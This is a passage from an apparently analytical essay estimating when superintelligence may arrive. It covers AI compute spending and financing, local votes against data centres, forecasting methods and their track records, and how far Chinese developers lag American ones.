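| 2026 | 0.15% of US output | 3% |
| 2027 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 2028 | 1.1% | 22% |
| 2029 | 3% | 58% |
| 2030 | 8% | 156% |

The industry as a whole has already passed 1%. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres. The industry can't follow the right-hand column much further, and it isn't trying to. Fitzgerald thinks the four biggest spenders may invest $1 trillion in 2027, up from about $730 billion in 2026. With better chips, that would buy about twice as much new compute as in 2026, rather than four times as much.

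A single company could keep growing its spending for longer by taking a larger share of the industry total. Its spending would reach 1% of US output in 2028, 3% in 2029 (as much as the entire industry spends now) and 8% by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

Progress would continue after spending levelled off. A constant budget would buy about 50% more compute each year, and the old chips would keep working. If algorithms also kept tripling in efficiency each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold in five years. However, the algorithmic gains may shrink if they depend on ever larger experiments.

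### Why the next few years matter most

If enough effective compute can produce superintelligence, nobody knows how much it would take. The simplest way to model this uncertainty is to treat each further doubling of compute as equally likely to be the one that suffices. The chance of a breakthrough in any year then depends on how many doublings occur that year.

With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, or about 3.6 doublings. Flat spending would reduce that to about 2.2 doublings and lower the annual chance by 40%. If algorithmic gains also fell, say to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would double only about 1.2 times a year, and the annual chance would be two-thirds lower than at present.

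If nobody has built superintelligence by about 2030, it becomes less likely to arrive in any given year after that, unless something else speeds up. This is also a reason to doubt forecasts that extend the past five years' growth through the next ten.

The assumption of equal chances is crude. A new kind of algorithm might appear at any time, whatever the size of data centres. AI could also contribute enough to economic growth, or to its own research, to keep the boom going. And the slowdown would probably be gradual, since companies will reach their limits at different times.

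### Who is paying

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investment, was $62 billion over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in during the latest quarter.

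The IEA considers data-centre investment too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had capital spending of $51.4 billion in one quarter, or 121% of the cash its operations generated. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares.

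Very little of this money depends on anyone believing in superintelligence. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of the word on earnings calls, found none for Amazon or Google in October. Amazon instead told investors that its cloud business could grow more than 40% in each of the next two years. Meta (2026) is an exception. Mark Zuckerberg described its quarter as progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone", in a release that also reported a 37% fall in operating income. But if ordinary customers are paying for most of the build-out, it would continue even without executives' interest in superintelligence.

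The specialist AI companies need outside money more. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on November 19 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is more than one and a half times what OpenAI planned to spend on compute this year, and would cover the whole industry's AI investment for about a month. The shares rose 17% on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by December 4.

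OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, and its quarterly revenue had almost tripled in a year. But in the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). To break even on that revenue, it would have had to cut its costs by about half.

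Financing on this scale puts pressure on the companies that receive it. Google expects its servers to last about six years, so servers bought for $6 billion lose roughly $1 billion of value a year whether or not they bring in revenue. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. A company with such obligations has a strong reason to sell more AI services quickly, and one that loses money every quarter must also persuade investors to fund the next quarter.

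Investors don't always push for more spending, though. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results showed slowing growth in search and heavy spending, and Amazon's dropped about 7% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's rose about 4% after its cloud revenue grew 48%. Shareholders seem willing to pay for the build-out as long as they can see what it earns.

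### If investors withdrew

A loss of confidence would affect some companies more than others. Over the past year the four giants generated slightly more cash than they invested, so they could have paid for roughly the present level of construction themselves, but not for much growth. If Alphabet had limited its investment last quarter to the cash from its operations, it would have invested about $42 billion, a cut of less than a fifth and still far more than the $24 billion it invested a year earlier.

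OpenAI would be in more trouble. It would probably cut spending on research and training before spending on the computers that serve paying customers, so progress at the frontier could slow more than sales of AI. Companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out would also suffer. 张 reported that the shares and bonds of one such company, CoreWeave, fell sharply in October amid doubts about how long the financing could last.

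The trouble could then spread to cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent OpenAI and Anthropic most of their compute and depend partly on those payments for growth. If the AI companies cut back, the cloud companies would have less revenue and less reason to build data centers. TSMC might then cancel or delay factories. Because new ones take three to five years to build, chips could be scarce around 2030 even if investors came back in 2028.

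After a crash, the chips already installed would remain, and somebody would use them. Rivals already rent compute from one another. This year Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. A crash would probably leave more of the world's compute in the hands of the few companies with cash. It would delay superintelligence if building it requires much more compute than exists today, but would not necessarily prevent it.

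### Local resistance

Local opposition may be harder to overcome than investors' nervousness. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local data-centre measures, most of which would restrict construction. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which used a count by CNBC. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

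The opposition extends beyond the United States. In February, people in Johor, a centre of the industry in Malaysia, protested against AI infrastructure's water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Developers cannot easily move further from towns. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf.

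Whether data centres raise electricity bills depends on local supply. The IEA points out that new demand can lower prices where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the cost of the grid, and can raise them where supply is tight. Residents of a town where bills have already gone up won't be reassured by what happens in the average region.

Forty-one local votes can make the build-out slower and more expensive, particularly if the towns that refuse have good grid connections, but they can't stop it, because a company refused by one town can apply to another. The votes also show that a large technology project with strong commercial backing can lose, which people who claim that nobody can stop AI tend to overlook. The voters didn't have to settle whether superintelligence was possible or dangerous to decide that they didn't want a data centre.

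### What more compute can and cannot do

The build-out could give individual companies a very large amount of compute within a few years. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, and its chips keep getting a third more efficient each year, it would have the equivalent of about 19 million H100s by the end of 2027. That is almost as much AI compute as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A company with that much could train far larger models, run many more experiments and keep huge numbers of AI researchers working at once. If superintelligence needs only ten or a hundred times the compute of today's systems, a shortage of money or chips probably won't prevent it.

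Nobody knows whether chips, power and money are enough to build superintelligence. A trillion dollars of investment is good evidence that companies expect to sell AI services, but weak evidence of how intelligent the systems will become. Most of the compute could go to serving customers, or to training models that do the same kinds of work better but are no closer to making discoveries without help.

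Epoch AI also tracks capability, using an index that combines results from many tests. Training compute has been multiplying every year, while the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with about 6 before then. The faster rise began when OpenAI released models trained to reason at length before answering, so a change of method probably contributed as well as the extra chips. No score on the index marks superintelligence, and extending the line to 2036 would not show whether a system at that level could found a new science.

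## Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

### How far AI has got

AI has already overtaken people in parts of mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems helped settle 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had settled from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. The mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years ago AI systems could not reliably add two numbers.

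AI models still fail at most of the hard problems they try. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. No mathematician could do that across so many fields. The results took an average of only about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so the 6% may reflect OpenAI's budget more than the model's limits.

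Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, whereas other work has no such check. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers of software projects reject half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests, often because the code is poor or ignores the project's conventions. OpenAI's agents, as described earlier, finish fewer than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Ege Erdil doesn't expect AI to be able to beat every video game on the Steam store until next year, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

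Today's AI systems greatly exceed the best humans in some kinds of cognitive work, and forecasters disagree about how long it will take AI to do so in nearly all kinds.

### Extending the trend in task length

The best-known trend comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives software and research tasks to human experts and times the ones who succeed, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails at half the tasks that take an expert 12 hours, though it may finish the others in far less time.

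GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached about two hours in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Over the whole period the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, but growth has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a later post, estimated tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

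The table projects each of these rates forward from 12 hours in February 2026, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Horizon doubles every | Reaches one working month | Reaches one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | spring 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 135 days | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |

None of these dates is a forecast of superintelligence, because nobody knows what task length would correspond to it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), three forecasters who had long relied on time horizons called this a huge weakness. They weren't sure which horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. They also noted that people disagree about whether the curve should bend upwards, and that the choice can change the forecast enormously.

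The measurements are also getting less reliable. METR wrote in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. When a model can do almost every task in a test, the test can't clearly distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 30-hour one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes results, covers only public models, and not all of them, so it misses the stronger systems that companies keep for themselves.

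### Modelling the automation of research

A trend line leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to account for this. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how automated research could lead to superintelligence.

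*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* explains how the group forecast the later stages. The group estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or additional compute, then how much AI would speed up that work. If a gap would take people ten years, it takes two years if AI makes research five times faster on average, and five years if AI makes it only twice as fast. Both estimates are guesses about work that nobody has done yet, so the resulting date can be several years off even though it looks precise.

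The group's own revisions show how much its forecasts depend on these guesses. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a rebuilt version, made the forecast dates several years later, mainly because the group had changed the model. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

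### The November 2026 update

On November 10, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a lot. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

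They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is close to superintelligence as defined here, though beating the best experts is a lower bar than greatly exceeding them. The forecast is a large change for Eli Lifland, whose median in January for this milestone was around 2035.

The largest single reason was a report by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models, including unreleased ones, were improving on an index of many tests. Their scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 since then, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimated that improvement had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval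 of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In the *AI 2027* scenario, progress reaches that speed around April 2027, so reality would be five months ahead of the scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

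| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
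| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

The methods are not independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Most use information from one company over about a year, and the most aggressive one assumes the 1.7 figure is correct. The latest date rests on employees' self-reports, which METR distrusts. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR judged that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people struggle to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

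The 1.7 estimate is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.24 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The drop might mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an artefact.

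Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The acceleration shows up in internal models, so someone looking only at public ones can still argue, as Mowshowitz concedes, that the pace has barely changed apart from one jump.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. When a measurement and a model disagree this much, either could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked mostly for faults in the model and came to no firm conclusion about what they were. They had good reason to move their dates earlier, but a guess this uncertain doesn't seem strong enough to justify moving a median by years in three months.

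### Surveys, panels and markets

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others a similar-sounding question, when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116.

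The answers to two versions of a question differed by almost seventy years, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Researchers know a lot about their own field but rarely practise forecasting. Both questions also covered physical work, which superintelligence doesn't have to do. The survey took place in 2023, before most of the progress described above.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, repeatedly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In 2025 it gave them three descriptions of AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each one as the best match. In the description with the fastest progress, AI outdoes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks, which would put it well on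 the way to superintelligence. The experts gave this description 23% on average, a substantial probability even then.

Small groups of practised forecasters can react faster. Sentinel, one such group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Nextgov/FCW, *'I was seriously wrong'*, November 2026). Pooling opinions helps when people make different mistakes, because these partly cancel out, but it helps much less when everyone has read the same few reports about the same few companies.

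Prediction markets also give traders less incentive to bet on distant, world-changing events. A trader who bets correctly on superintelligence in 2035 has to tie up money for nine years, and may find that the winnings matter little in a world run by machines. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI forecasting systems that beat the markets by wide margins. These systems learn from questions that resolve within days or months, and they have no past arrivals of superintelligence to learn from.

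### The case for later dates

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that after a method is invented, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it will be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

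They are probably right that hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly. But slow adoption delays the effects of superintelligence more than its arrival, since a machine in one company's data centre could meet the definition while most businesses still made little use of AI. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own products. Slow adoption would delay the arrival of superintelligence only if AI needs wide use to improve, for instance because it can learn some kinds of work only by doing them for real customers.

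Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence always produces much better results. They argue that some tasks have so much irreducible uncertainty that trained people are already close to the limit of possible performance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The systems Alexander describes are evidence against that prediction.

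A stronger objection is that AI may be improving much less at work that nobody can check quickly. The tests behind METR's 1.9 mostly have clear goals and verifiable answers, as do proofs. If AI companies are getting better mainly at training models on such tasks, the scores could keep rising while AI remained mediocre at choosing a research direction or running an organisation. AI would then be superhuman at many tasks but still fall short of superintelligence. It would have to learn the remaining skills from slow or ambiguous feedback, as people do, and nobody has shown that today's methods can do this at a superhuman level.

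This objection doesn't include an estimate of how long the delay would be. Training on checkable tasks might also improve general judgement, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's tests, described earlier, found that Claude has become better at spotting a researcher's wrong turns but still rarely improves on a good decision.

Few informed sceptics now rule out an early date. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Patel interviewed them together and found that they agreed on much more than he had expected.

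Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the danger of superintelligence very seriously, also did not go as far as the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He thought the shift towards earlier dates was broadly right, but that many people were only then catching up with what the companies had told them for months.

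### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it 2.3%, and specialists in the field gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Grace's survey had a similar problem, since its 50% date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than that of a nearly identical survey one year before.

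People who follow AI closely have overestimated the speed of progress more often than they have underestimated it. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by the summer. Progress was only somewhat faster than usual. He then seems to have expected too little progress for 2026, if METR is right.

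*AI 2027* has the most detailed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the measures they could check was about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, after looking at more data, they raised that figure to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario is hard to grade because progress is about a quarter slower than predicted on most measures but five months ahead on one, and the November update gives that one measure a lot of weight.

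In the *AI 2027* forecast, 2027 was the single most likely year, but the authors' medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* called the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, so most of the probability was on slower outcomes. The forecast is therefore not a timetable, and it will not have failed just because the scenario hasn't happened by January 2028.

Another forecast can be tested sooner. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed judging the forecast clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate any of several large categories of work, including nearly all AI research.

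### Who benefits from short dates

By the time *AI 2027* was published, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Their companies need investors to pay for data centres that current revenue can't fully justify, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon makes the spending look sensible and helps with hiring.

This is a reason to discount what executives say, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now argues for a pause. Amodei also wants the frontier to slow down, and a company that convinces governments that superintelligence is a year or two away invites regulation. Safety organisations have an interest too, because alarming forecasts bring them attention and donations. The sceptics aren't disinterested either. Erdil, for example, co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work. Forecasters' track records and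 methods are a better guide than their motives, although neither is very good.

### The chance of superintelligence by 2036

Erdil knows the evidence well, and his estimate is low. He gives full automation a 20% chance of arriving before 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the chance is spread evenly over the years between, he gives it about a 40% chance by the end of 2036. This may be slightly too low for superintelligence, because full automation also includes physical work.

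The AI Futures Project gives a high forecast, with a 35–65% chance that superintelligence arrives before 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, and the next nine years carry only the same chance, the total would be between 58% and 88%. The project would presumably give a higher figure. But its dates depend heavily on one uncertain report, and it has changed them by years more than once.

A reasonable estimate therefore seems to be a 60% chance, roughly, that AI will clearly surpass top experts in virtually all cognitive work by 2036, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Anything from 40% to 80% is defensible. The estimate should be lower, perhaps 50%, for the harder test set by Genewein and colleagues, which requires AI to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Superintelligence is more likely to arrive in the first five years of this period than in the last five,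 because spending on compute can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030.

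## Which companies and states could build it

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are best placed to build superintelligence by 2036, and xAI and Meta probably have enough money and chips to catch up with them. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have strong researchers but far less compute. One or two of them might manage it, especially if the Chinese government pooled the country's chips. That makes six or seven possible builders, all subject to either the American or the Chinese government.

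### How far behind the Chinese companies are

Most of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Analysts therefore often estimate the Chinese lag by comparing open-weight models with the closed ones that the leading American companies sell. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day on which a public closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it still led the open-weight models but was 93 days behind, because the leading model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

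Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking and other cybersecurity work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks, but the differences elsewhere were smaller.

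The Chinese companies are therefore between three and ten months behind, but it is harder to tell whether they are catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons to estimate that the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months, with open models 4.4 months behind. At those rates, the open models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR's tests no longer measure the strongest models well, which could make closed models seem to improve more slowly than they do.

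A lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. If the leader gains 12 points a year, a follower trailing by 8 points is eight months behind. If the leader speeds up to 24 points a year, the same 8 points equal four months. All these figures compare only public models. American companies have stronger models they haven't released, but Chinese companies have private models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

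Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, expects money to matter more than ability in the long run. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he says one way closed companies could pull ahead is by training their models directly on feedback from users. A company with more customers would then have more feedback to train on, as well as more revenue to spend on chips.

### Chips and export controls

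China is much further behind in compute. Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI chip clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15%. If China also had 15% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of that year, it had about 3 million. That is slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic had combined, but at least nine Chinese developers have to share it.

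American export controls are one reason China is short of advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell AI chips above certain performance limits to China. The controls also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Chinese company can't simply design an advanced AI chip and have TSMC make it. Further controls cover high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. ASML is the only manufacturer of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government doesn't let it sell them to China.

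The Commerce Department relaxed the limits in January 2026 and began to consider licences case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Nvidia could sell at most half as many of these chips to China as it sold in the United States, and its newer Blackwell chips remained above the limit. A million H200s would increase China's total compute by about a third. The number that arrive also depends on Chinese officials, who have at times told companies to buy domestic chips instead of American ones.

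Chinese companies have got around the export controls by renting chips in foreign data centres, which the original rules did not forbid, and smugglers have brought other chips into China. Kuo and Kuo (2026), in *Chips, spies and a lame duck*, discuss an allegation that restricted Nvidia chips reached China through a firm in Singapore. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total number of chips involved.

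Chinese chipmakers can't yet fill the gap. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and SMIC makes many of them with older machines, which takes more steps and produces more faulty chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have added 1% to the world's stock. Some private estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, mainly because Nvidia was improving faster.

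Huawei partly makes up for this by linking more chips together, which uses more electricity, but China has plenty of it. Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of essays in a Communist Party theory magazine, lists the world's largest power industry first among China's advantages in AI. The same essay says that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, and that its researchers are better at improving existing methods than at finding new ones.

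A country short of chips can still build a good model, as Moonshot AI has shown, but it can't run as many experiments or artificial researchers. The American lead in compute would therefore matter more if AI took over the research. But a decade is long enough for China to build a much better chip industry, and the export controls give it a strong reason to do so.

### How followers catch up

A follower has an easier job than the leader because it already knows what can be done. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek matched it with R1 after 130 days, by Raschka's measure, and published its method, which competitors could then use. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes the economist Chorzempa, who says Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on security and on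 making models do what their developers intend.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is more direct. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if each exchange contained a few thousand words, the total would be well under 1% of the text in a large pre-training run. The exchanges would be far more useful in post-training, where a model can learn a lot from a few good examples of how to solve a problem.

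A company can close suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning, but it can't sell access to the model without showing customers its answers. It could prevent distillation entirely by keeping the model for its own use. If the leading companies did this with their best models, followers would have less to copy and the lag would probably grow.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Even without documents, they remember which expensive experiments failed. The American companies constantly hire from one another, which helps explain why several of them are so close in capability. This movement may help China too, since Segal estimates that the country trains almost half of the world's top AI researchers, many of whom work in the United States.

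Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could eliminate the lag immediately. The thief wouldn't have to pay for the training. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up one or two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack weights and described five levels of protection. Only the highest is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, and reaching it would take years of work and help from governments.

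State hackers have succeeded against other well-defended targets. Statecraft & Strategy's *A Widening Chinese Challenge in Cyberspace* (2026) describes an American warning in May 2023 about a large Chinese operation that had penetrated US infrastructure. Strong security slows a company's own researchers, who would have to work on isolated machines and share less with colleagues. A company in a close race is therefore tempted to delay security measures, even though weak security makes its lead less valuable.

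Stealing a model doesn't make the thief an equal competitor. The thief still needs chips to run it, and it gets out of date within months unless the thief can improve it. Theft is most dangerous if the model can do AI research, because the thief could then use it to develop better models. But a country with a fifth of its rival's compute could run only about a fifth as many copies.

### What a national project could add

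Governments could also try to build superintelligence themselves. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Under its plan, companies rather than a government laboratory would build the system. Congress would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long contracts and funding, and the Pentagon would give their orders the highest priority with suppliers. The commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme.

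President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. Under the order, the Department of Energy must connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The companies supply AI to the government, which isn't trying to build a better frontier model than theirs.

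In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that a project funded at the same share of national output as the Apollo programme at its peak, about $244 billion a year, could have the equivalent of 27 million H100 GPUs by the end of 2027. The project could then train a model with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4.

| Who | End of | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
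| OpenAI | 2025 | 1.7 million |
| All of China (rough estimate) | 2025 | 3 million |
| OpenAI, if its power forecast holds | 2027 | 19 million |
| American national project | 2027 | 27 million |

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly as much in the third quarter of 2026 as the hypothetical project would spend in a year. Government money would still help, since a government can borrow more than a company and doesn't have to earn a profit. But in the next few years the extra money would mostly raise the price of chips, because TSMC can't build factories any faster for a government.

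A government would add more through its legal powers. It could give one project priority for chips and turbines, offer federal land, shorten environmental reviews and overrule a town that didn't want a data centre. It could also pool the chips and discoveries that companies now keep from one another. Its intelligence agencies could help protect the weights, but secrecy might still fail, as it did when Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the Manhattan Project's plutonium bomb.

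State control could also slow the work. Security clearances take months and would exclude many of the foreign-born researchers the field depends on. Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues repeat one another's mistakes. Merging three rival companies would take time, and some of their best staff would leave. Using their chips for a secret project would cut off the customers who pay for new chips. Segal also warns that a government could slow innovation by overstepping or politicising its relationship with AI companies. He cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

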